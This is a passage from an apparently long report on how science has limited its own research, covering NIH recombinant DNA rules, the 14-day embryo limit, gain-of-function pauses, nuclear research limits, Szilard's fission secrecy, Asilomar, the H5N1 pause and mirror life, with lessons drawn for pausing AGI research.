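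One of the two breaches took place at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where in January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher, was racing groups at Harvard and elsewhere to copy the rat insulin gene in bacteria. The best available carrier for the gene was pBR322, which a neighbouring UCSF laboratory had just built. The NIH committee provisionally approved pBR322 in mid-January, but the guidelines also required the NIH director to certify it. A colleague who heard about the approval in a call from Miami phoned Ullrich, who took the news as permission to use pBR322. Peter Seeburg, another UCSF researcher, made the same mistake with the gene for growth hormone.

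According to Cook-Deegan, Ullrich knew by 4 February that the director had not certified the carrier, but still confirmed on 2 March that he had the gene. His head of department discussed the problem with the NIH's deputy director, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. After the NIH certified an older carrier, he repeated the work with it. UCSF announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the first attempt, which a reporter at the journal *Science* made public in late September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that by October other scientists were asking how UCSF had finished so quickly when a Harvard group under the same rules was taking much longer.

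Neither the university nor the NIH punished anyone, and a patent lawsuit later revealed facts that both investigations had missed. An agency that both promotes and polices a field has a reason to keep a small violation quiet. The NIH had a further reason, because Congress was considering bills that would have replaced the guidelines with stricter law. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach in the spring might have swayed the debate.

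The rule had also pushed Ullrich to use a less safe carrier than pBR322 before the NIH certified pBR322 in July. Tests finished in May had shown that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was among the safest systems available. The committee met every three months, even though the scientists were competing day to day.

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had served on the committee that drafted the guidelines, and he openly called the hazards imaginary. When an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments, the agency froze his recombinant DNA grants for five months, a worse outcome than Ullrich's. Investigators concluded that Thomas had followed the safety rules throughout.

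The other real breach was deliberate. Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow. In May 1979 he applied to the university committee that protects human subjects. Because the genes were recombinant DNA, a second committee would normally have reviewed the biological hazard. Cline and his colleagues proposed to avoid this review by cutting the DNA into pieces beforehand, so that it would no longer count as recombinant. According to Cook-Deegan, this arguably made the treatment more dangerous and less likely to work.

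After more than a year without a decision, Cline treated a young woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy in July 1980. He used whole recombinant DNA, although he had told the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not. The UCLA committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished in Italy. Rumours spread among blood researchers and reached an ethicist at the NIH. The ethicist telephoned Cline, who denied them. The NIH wrote to the university in September, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October.

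Cline had worked abroad and paid for the treatments mainly with non-federal money, but the rules still applied to him. The federal board that heard his appeal explained in DAB (1982) that the guidelines by then covered all recombinant DNA work sponsored by any institution that received NIH support, whoever paid for the experiment. The board upheld the NIH's decision to withhold $162,283. Cline also lost other grants and his post as head of department, and the NIH required advance approval of his future work with patients or recombinant DNA.

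Cook-Deegan regards this as a fitting punishment, since Cline apparently wanted fame and lost his reputation. The punishment worked because he depended on grants and on the opinion of colleagues. In both cases, though, the enforcers learned what had happened from the press or from people in the field, which was small and gossipy, and not from a routine check.

The guidelines called for a review at least once a year, but the NIH did not publish its first amendments until December 1978. As experiments made the hazards look unlikely, it published four more rounds by the end of 1980 and relaxed the rules rapidly over the next few years. According to an estimate in the foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, the whole affair set research back by two or three years at most. That delay was reasonable if the danger was real, but later evidence, which nobody had in 1976,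 suggests that the danger was mostly not real and the delay therefore had little benefit.

The NIH was slower to fill gaps in its guidelines than to loosen restrictions. The original guidelines dealt mainly with bacteria and cells in dishes. Biologists then moved on to whole crops and farm animals, and local committees asked what containment they should require. According to the Federal Register (1994), the NIH did not add detailed procedures for these experiments until that year, eighteen years after the first edition.

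### The 14-day limit on embryo research

A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the British rule on human embryo research in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025) explains that nobody may grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes sooner. The streak is a thin band of cells that marks where the body's long axis will form. By about this stage an embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people consider this stage the start of an individual.

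Warnock wanted a limit that people could apply, and she did not claim that biology had dictated the number. *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (BioEdge, 2026) quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14". British researchers need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson says that they must account for every embryo. An inspector can therefore check compliance from two dates in a logbook, whereas an inspector of biological weapons would have to ask what the scientist intended or guess what the experiment might lead to.

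No licensed British laboratory is publicly known to have broken the 14-day limit. Compliance in the first twenty-five years is almost no evidence that the rule restrained researchers, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for two weeks. That changed in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped. No federal law required the New York team to stop, but it followed the same limit in professional guidelines. Its decision is better evidence of restraint than the earlier compliance.

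Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that supports embryo research, says the rule also discourages researchers from permitted projects that come close to the 14-day limit. The charity is an interested party, but its account is plausible. A scientist who overruns by a day faces prosecution, and an experiment that might need observations from day 15 to explain those from day 13 is a poor use of a donated embryo.

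Once scientists could grow human embryos in the lab for 14 days, they began asking lawmakers to extend the 14-day limit on this research. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its own 14-day limit in May 2021. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021), it did not replace it with a longer one. The society now wants committees to review each proposal to grow embryos past 14 days. Its guidance cannot override national law, so British researchers still have to stop at 14 days.

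The British regulator, the HFEA, preferred to keep a limit in days but make it longer. In 2024 it recommended extending the limit to 28 days, as BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported. It argued that researchers could now sustain embryos past two weeks and learn something useful from them. Parliament would have to make the change, and PoliticsHome notes that it has updated the Act only once in 35 years. The Nuffield Council began a review to inform any reform, and in May 2026 the HFEA expected the council's report that autumn, according to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 May 2026* (2026).

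On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research, where the law had previously allowed only those left over from fertility treatment. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the new law still forbids anyone to keep the embryos for more than 14 days or implant them. This is a small piece of evidence against the fear, held by opponents of extending the 14-day limit, that a limit changed once will be changed again.

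Since about 2021, several groups have grown stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos, without an egg or sperm. A limit counted in days doesn't work for these models, because they have no day zero and can skip some stages of development, so nobody can say how old they are in embryo terms. It is also doubtful that British law counts most of them as embryos. In 2024, British scientists and the Progress Educational Trust introduced a voluntary code for research on these models, under which a committee reviews the riskier projects.

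### Dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. In 2011 two laboratories, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Influenza researchers paused such work in 2012, and American officials began writing rules for it.

The US government's policy of March 2012 listed 15 germs and toxins, among them anthrax, Ebola and highly pathogenic bird flu, and seven effects, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. A federally funded project needed special review only if it involved a listed agent and might produce a listed effect. Researchers could tell within minutes whether the policy applied to them. But the coronavirus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak was not listed, so the policy did not require special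 review of a project that tried to make it spread more easily.

In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

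The pause initially stopped 21 NIH projects. The agency later let ten resume, five on influenza and five on MERS. The pause's wording had covered MERS work that few people wanted to stop. Ordinary mice do not get MERS, so researchers who wanted to test vaccines had to adapt either the mouse or the virus, and a virus adapted to make mice ill seems more dangerous in a mammal. The exemptions probably spared useful research, but they also meant that the pause stopped about half as much work as first announced.

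Officials also had to predict the results of experiments. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, whether the pause applied to its grant for work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which was combining parts of bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth argued that it did not, because nobody had shown that the viruses infected people. The NIH agreed, on the condition that the researchers stop and report it if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In a later experiment, mice given one of the modified viruses became sicker than mice given the original. The NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately, while EcoHealth said it had disclosed the result in a routine report in 2018. The NIH also said that these viruses were too different from the one that causes covid-19 to have been its source.

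The tenfold threshold was a sensible attempt to replace a forecast with a measurement. However, it relied on the researchers to report that measurement, and an official in Maryland could not observe the experiment in Wuhan.

The Department of Health and Human Services ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. The new framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning germs that someone had made more transmissible or virulent and that would probably spread uncontrollably in people and cause serious disease. It did not cover unmodified natural strains, and it exempted surveillance and vaccine development. If the funding agency thought a proposal might fall under the framework, it sent the proposal to a department committee, which weighed the risks, benefits and alternatives before the agency decided whether to fund the work.

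By 2021 the committee had reviewed three projects. Either very few scientists were proposing dangerous work, or the funding agency was not sending it to the committee. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had not explained what it meant by research "reasonably anticipated" to create such a pathogen. Staff at the funding agency therefore had to apply an undefined standard to their own grants, which gives reason to suspect, but does not prove, that they sent too few projects for review.

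The framework did not cover research funded from other sources. In 2022 scientists at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the covid-19 virus, and the resulting virus killed eight out of ten mice in one experiment. The early strain alone killed all the mice infected with it. Officials at the NIH said they would have expected to hear about the plan. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had approval from its own biosafety committee and the city's health authorities.

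The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It merged the older rules and sorted research into two categories. Category 1 covered a much longer list of agents and nine kinds of experiment, with review mainly at the researcher's institution. Category 2 covered work that might create or enhance a pandemic pathogen and added a department-level review. The scientist in charge would make the first assessment, as under the 1976 guidelines.

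On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research". It ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused it elsewhere until the White House science office wrote a replacement policy, which was due within 120 days. Violators could lose federal grants for up to five years. The order also required officials to plan for controls on research done without federal money, which no earlier policy had covered.

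The order's broad definition covered research that makes an infectious agent more harmful or transmissible and could have "significant societal consequences". The NIH asked researchers to identify their own projects, then suspended dozens, including some on tuberculosis, which scientists have to study in drug-resistant forms in order to treat it. The September 2025 deadline for a replacement passed without one. At the start of 2026, the pause was still in force and its scope was still unsettled. Since 2012, researchers had worked under two lists, a pause, a review framework, a merged policy and another pause.

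### Nuclear research in occupied Germany and in Iran

Outside powers have twice written detailed limits on another country's nuclear research and sent inspectors to enforce them. In April 1946 the Allied Control Council, through which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France governed occupied Germany, issued Law No. 25 on scientific research. One schedule listed fields in which Germans could do no applied research, including nuclear physics, rockets and military aircraft, and another listed fields that required permission. Germans could do basic research unless it was essentially military or needed equipment valuable for military work. Institutes needed authorisation to operate and had to report on their work, and violators could go to prison.

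In physics, whether research was allowed depended mostly on the equipment it used. Werner Heisenberg, who had led much of Germany's wartime uranium research, settled at an institute in Göttingen under British supervision. He was free to do theoretical work on superconductivity and turbulence but not to build a reactor. Inspectors could have noticed a pile of uranium and graphite, though they could not have known what he was thinking.

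West Germany started its first reactor in 1957, two years after the occupation formally ended. The law and the Western rules that replaced it probably account for part of the delay, along with ruined laboratories, poverty and the departure of many scientists. Some of those scientists went to the Soviet Union, which put them to work on its bomb even though, as an occupying power, it had helped to forbid such research in Germany. Occupation officials used the rules to stop at least one export. In 1954 they seized three gas centrifuges that German scientists had built for Brazil, which received them after the restrictions ended.

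Four armies backed this rule, so few other rules on research have been enforced as strongly. It is a poor model for any rule that a sovereign government would have to accept voluntarily.

Iran accepted limits on centrifuge research in an agreement with six powers in July 2015. Its centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. With a better design, Iran would need fewer machines and could use a building that is easier to hide, so the negotiators restricted the development of new designs as well as the number of working machines. For ten years Iran could test only four advanced models with uranium, and only in small numbers. For example, it could run at most ten IR-4 centrifuges together. In the larger tests of the IR-6 and IR-8, welded pipes had to mix the enriched and depleted gas back together, so that Iran could learn how well the machines worked without keeping any enriched uranium.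 Inspectors could check compliance by counting centrifuges and looking at the welds.

The 2015 nuclear agreement allowed Iran to design new centrifuges by computer simulation, and required approval from a joint commission only before Iran built a prototype. This was probably wise, because a ban on simulations would have been unenforceable, whereas a prototype requires special materials and a workshop, which inspectors can look for.

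Section T of the agreement covered research on the weapon itself. Iran promised not to design or use computer models that simulate a nuclear explosion. It also gave up certain detonators, neutron sources and high-speed cameras, though the commission could approve some of this equipment for other purposes. But Section T gave inspectors no list of sites or declarations to check. Yukiya Amano, who headed the IAEA, said in 2017 that his agency's tools in this area were limited, and Russia denied that the agency had any mandate there. Simulations are also harder for inspectors to find than high-speed cameras, because they can run on an ordinary computer in any office without leaving evidence elsewhere.

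The agency already knew that such work could stay hidden for years. In December 2015 it concluded, with the help of intelligence from member states, that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009.

Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's main limits until the United States withdrew in May 2018. The research limits lasted about four years, until Iran abandoned them in September 2019 and began running larger groups of advanced centrifuges. Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran was gaining knowledge that nobody could take back. A government can dismantle machines or ship uranium abroad, as Iran did under the agreement, but Iran's engineers will remember how to build an IR-6 centrifuge. Limits on research are therefore mainly useful while they are in force.

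### Lists, numbers and judgement

Researchers could read the lists in advance, but the lists shared the flaw of defining a danger by a feature that turned out not to matter much. Cline proposed to chop up the DNA, which took it off the list without reducing the risk to his patients. SARS was not among the 15 agents that American officials listed in 2012, though it was no safer than some of them. Lists can also forbid too much, because their drafters cannot foresee every use of a technique. Cook-Deegan gives the example of mitochondrial donation, which many laws against inherited genetic change would forbid although their drafters had never thought of it.

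A numerical limit leaves less to argue about, but inspectors must be able to count the quantity it restricts, and that quantity must rise with whatever people are worried about. Days in a dish meet both conditions for natural embryos, and the number of centrifuges met them for uranium enrichment. Compute thresholds for AI follow the same reasoning, but they become less effective as better training methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. The embryo limit doesn't have this weakness, because nobody has found a way to make a natural embryo reach the day-20 stage of development by day 10.

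Case-by-case review is the best approach for handling unexpected developments. Cook-Deegan contrasts the NIH committee, which announced in the 1980s that it would "not at present" consider proposals for inherited genetic changes, with the German parliament, which made such changes a crime. If a good medical reason for them appeared, the committee could change its policy after an announcement, but Germany would need a new statute.

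However, a rule that requires review can become a ban if the reviewing body closes. American regulations of the 1970s barred federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation unless an Ethics Advisory Board had examined the project. The board lost its budget to another commission and closed in 1980. The requirement stayed in force until 1993, so no project could qualify, and the result was a ban on federal funding that Congress had never voted for.

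Fertility research continued in those years, and private clinics paid for it out of patients' fees and donations. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that, by refusing to fund the work, the government had given up its most direct means of influencing it. Cook-Deegan wrote that failure to fund the research "led to inability to control it or even monitor it".

This weakness comes from enforcing a rule through grants, and rules that describe permitted research can be enforced in other ways. The British embryo law also describes what is allowed, but it applies to every laboratory in the country, so private clinics need a licence just as universities do. This difference matters a lot for AGI because companies pay for most of the largest training runs. A condition on public grants would apply to a doctoral student using eight chips but not to those companies.

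## Scientists who paused or withheld their own work

The NIH guidelines of 1976 and the later American rules on dangerous pathogens both followed halts that scientists themselves had called. Such a halt is the simplest form of a code of conduct, in which the people able to do the work agree not to do it or not to publish it.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, traces his campaign for secrecy through private papers and interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought that his chain reaction wouldn't work and that secrecy was alien to science.

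News of fission reached New York in January 1939. If a uranium nucleus released more than one neutron when it split, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and a bomb might be possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down an unlikely danger and to Szilard meant assuming the danger was real.

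On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris, that he might soon cable a proposal to hold back publication. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had found the same thing. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to have the journal delay publishing them. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would submit papers as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British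 physicists agreed to support the plan, as did a group in Washington and Niels Bohr, who doubted that it would work.

Joliot refused. His first cable called the plan very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already publicised the Washington group's work. Szilard replied that this work concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron emission, but Joliot cabled back that he preferred to publish. Weart gives several other reasons for the refusal. The French disliked secrecy on principle, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also hoped to develop nuclear power and feared losing funding if someone else published first. Later that April, in a letter in the Joliot-Szilard correspondence, Joliot accepted an agreement in principle but insisted that it would have to cover every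 laboratory likely to work on the question.

The Columbia group gave up on Szilard's pact after a few weeks and published. On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart credits this paper with prompting physicists in Britain and Germany to approach their governments, which then began to support research.

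After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard withheld a paper on reactor design in February 1940 and urged others to do the same. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, a figure useful for designing a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But two Berkeley physicists published a paper on the first step of that process in June, because they had not noticed its connection to fission.

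Their article drew protests and strengthened the case for a review system. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee under the National Research Council. The committee released the harmless papers and circulated the others privately, and Breit expected to publish those eventually with their original dates. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American account, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart places it around the start of June. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, although it had no legal power. Wartime government secrecy later replaced this system, and the Atomic Energy Act followed.

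Weart suggests that withholding the carbon figure may have changed the course of the war. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Anderson had measured how likely a carbon nucleus is to capture a neutron, and their figure was 3.0 millibarns. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured about 7.5, and a colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. The Germans abandoned graphite, a form of carbon, for heavy water, which they never had enough of. If Fermi had published his result, they might have realised that Bothe's was wrong.

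In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) tested this account against the German reports and found it mostly mistaken. Werner Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3 in 1939, so German physicists already had a figure that conflicted with Bothe's. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found that Bothe's graphite contained boron, a strong neutron absorber, which explained much of the difference. Using modern data, Park and colleagues calculate that Bothe's graphite absorbed 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the purest graphite in Fermi's successful reactor of 1942. That purity came mainly from an unusually clean petroleum coke that a Pennsylvania refinery happened to produce. Fermi's own 3.0 was probably a lucky error, since a repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

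The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. A published American figure might have encouraged the Germans to look harder for clean graphite, but they were already short of coke for steel. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (2023) concludes that the project did no work on a bomb or on plutonium. Withholding the carbon figure therefore probably delayed Germany very little. It may have hindered the Allies, because the French physicists who escaped to Britain also favoured heavy water, and the British followed their lead.

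Withholding research can also alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

The failed attempt in 1939 makes a stronger case for secrecy, because the French paper prompted government programmes in at least two countries. But Szilard and his colleagues meant both attempts to keep their results from Germany, not to stop the research. They carried on, and their work led to the American bomb.

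### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

Molecular biologists went further and stopped doing some experiments. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined bacterial DNA to DNA from a virus that can cause cancer. Berg planned to put the result into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, raised concerns, and Berg dropped the plan after discussing it with colleagues. The following year, at a conference on nucleic acids, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. The audience voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy formed a committee under Berg.

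In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or for new antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee also asked scientists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue.

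In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) writes that everyone observed the moratorium. This is believable for university laboratories, where scientists gained little from experiments they could not publish, but less so for the Soviet weapons laboratories, which were taking up genetic engineering in the same years and kept their work secret anyway.

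Scientists had several reasons to comply. The signatories included many of the best-known people in the field, and the pause was due to end after a conference, so nobody had to give up a line of research permanently. Grace lists the cooperation of funding bodies and the risk of legal liability among the factors that mattered. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* also quotes participants who dreaded "heavy legislation" from Congress and thought that writing their own guidelines was the fastest way to resume work.

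More than a hundred people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could resume in laboratories whose containment matched the estimated risk, and that a few should still wait. The dissenters included three current or future Nobel laureates. One was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind. The moratorium had lasted about seven months. The NIH guidelines replaced the conference's recommendations in 1976.

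Critics say the agenda was too narrow because the organisers excluded both the genetic engineering of people and military uses. Berg later replied that a meeting of a few days had to concentrate on immediate safety, and that scientists could deal with the other questions when they became pressing. That is a good answer for human genetic engineering, which was decades away, but a weaker one for weapons, since the Soviet programme was already under way. However, David Baltimore, another organiser, told Grace that natural organisms still make more promising weapons than engineered ones, so the omission may not have mattered much.

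Another criticism is that a small invited group, many of whom wanted to do the experiments, decided how much risk everyone else should bear. Grace doubts that the participants had the necessary expertise in epidemiology and infectious disease, which weakens the defence that only specialists could judge the risk. A better defence is that journalists attended and outsiders could reopen the decision. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents who were not specialists in the field studied it. The panel let the work proceed with some extra safeguards. This suggests that self-interest had not badly distorted the scientists' advice, though one city is weak evidence.

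### Bird flu, 2012–13

By early 2012 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could become able to spread easily between people, and each made a virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier's group introduced a few mutations into an H5N1 virus and passed it from ferret to ferret ten times. Kawaoka's group put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic. The ferrets that caught either virus through the air survived.

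In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause. They would not make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the ones they had already made, but they would continue to test natural strains. The scientists who most wanted to do these experiments therefore set the terms of the pause themselves. They still thought the work was important and wanted time to explain its benefits and to let governments and others discuss the risks.

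Sixty days was not enough for that discussion. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization recommended extending the pause and publishing both studies in full. The American board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both were published by the end of June. The pause delayed further experiments, but other laboratories could still learn how to do the original ones.

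The researchers declared the pause over on 23 January 2013, a year after it began. They asked colleagues in countries that had not yet decided on conditions for the research, including the United States, to keep waiting, along with anyone abroad who used US funding. The US government issued its funding criteria the next month. By August, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 20 colleagues had announced plans for similar experiments on H7N9, a bird flu that had recently begun to infect people in China. The government imposed its own funding pause in 2014.

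Nobody is known to have broken the 2012 pause. The few laboratories that could do this work waited a year, six times as long as they had offered, even though they were competing with one another. But they did not give the work up, and their H7N9 plans suggest that the public debate hadn't changed their view of the work's value.

### Mirror life

Many molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Natural proteins are made almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but chemists already make mirror proteins and DNA, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

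In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium without strong evidence that it would be safe. They published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise their targets the same way, so a mirror bacterium might evade both. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans", as quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Several of them had hoped to create mirror organisms, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, but their own analysis changed their minds. The researchers estimated that the ability to create such organisms was at least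 a decade away.

More than 150 experts then met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, and other groups met in Manchester and Washington that September. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of the Washington workshop, reports that the field has not agreed on how large the risk is or where research should stop. One participant suggested a mirror ribosome as a red line. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version might help researchers make a mirror cell that copies itself. Another participant thought it was too early to identify measures to reduce the risk. Others doubted that mirror cells would thrive in nature, where they might struggle to find food they could digest.

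Organizations have made recommendations before scientists have agreed on the science. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. According to ECOticias, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. Two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. Such refusals could matter because this research has depended on grants, including nearly $4 million that the US National Science Foundation gave for two related projects in 2019.

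In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reported. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argued in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that prevention has to come before the first organism exists, because even that organism might be impossible to contain. They want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying, and to work openly with China on shared restraint. Unlike Szilard, they consider secrecy infeasible and destabilising. Scientists and regulators were still discussing the options at a conference in Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to KZ24's Russian-language *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

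Kalra and colleagues report that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. The scientists behind the 2024 warning believe that nobody is actively pursuing mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Both could be true, since a laboratory can state a distant goal without working on it. No ban on mirror life has been tested, and the absence of mirror bacteria is not yet evidence of restraint, just as compliance with the 14-day embryo rule was little evidence of it before 2016. A laboratory that had the ability and money to make a mirror ribosome, and stopped, would be better evidence.

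### Small fields and large ones

The scientists in these cases mostly knew one another. A few dozen people signed the H5N1 and mirror life warnings, and in 1939 Szilard could reach most of the important laboratories with a handful of letters and cables. If Joliot was right that a pact has to include everyone, it becomes much harder to reach as the number of laboratories grows. If each laboratory independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, five would all agree about 59% of the time, but fifty would do so only about 0.5% of the time. Real laboratories influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative. A strong leader can persuade many to join, but a prominent refusal can also lead the rest to abandon the pact, as Joliot's did.

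Small fields also tended to rely on a few journals and funders. Breit could control American fission papers through a few editors, and biologists in the 1970s knew that the NIH might later refuse them grants. Neither kind of pressure works well on AI companies, which can fund themselves and need not publish. The doctoral student with eight chips is closer to Berg's colleagues. If the leading people in her field asked for a pause, she would have to consider how her supervisor, reviewers and future employers might react if she refused.

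Commercial stakes were modest in all four cases, and none of the groups had to give up something that customers were already paying for. Joliot refused partly out of hope for nuclear power. Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Stanley Cohen's gene-splicing method in November 1974, during the moratorium, but Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the company that would commercialize the method, until 1976. The flu researchers had no product to sell, and the scientists who warned about mirror life deliberately exempted mirror molecules, the part of the field with commercial promise.

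More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter on pausing AI training, but most of them were not training AI systems themselves, so their signatures could not substitute for the agreement of the people doing that work.

Companies can withhold results more easily than they can pause research, because they often have a commercial reason for secrecy. Harvard International Review notes that OpenAI declined to explain in detail how it trained GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Such secrecy may slow a rival, as Szilard hoped it would slow Germany, but it does not limit the company's own research.

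The longest completed pause lasted a year, and its participants always expected to resume. A halt on AGI research might have to last much longer, while computers and training methods improved and the reward for breaking it grew. The history of these small fields doesn't show how many companies would keep to the halt under that pressure.

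## Comparisons across cases and models of technology races

*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve moratoria. Its survey of earlier research found no study that drew on more than two cases. Seven of the twelve came from diplomacy, including those on nuclear testing, commercial whaling and territorial claims in Antarctica. The other five concerned recombinant DNA, fetal research, human cloning, gain-of-function research on viruses, and genetically modified crops in the European Union.

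They concluded that what makes a moratorium effective depends on why people want one. A moratorium meant to manage a risk has to stop the dangerous activity without stopping the research that would show how dangerous it is, and it has to last until outsiders trust the result. By this standard, they rate the recombinant DNA moratorium as highly effective. They rate the bird flu pause lower, because critics found the resulting controls so permissive that opposition grew.

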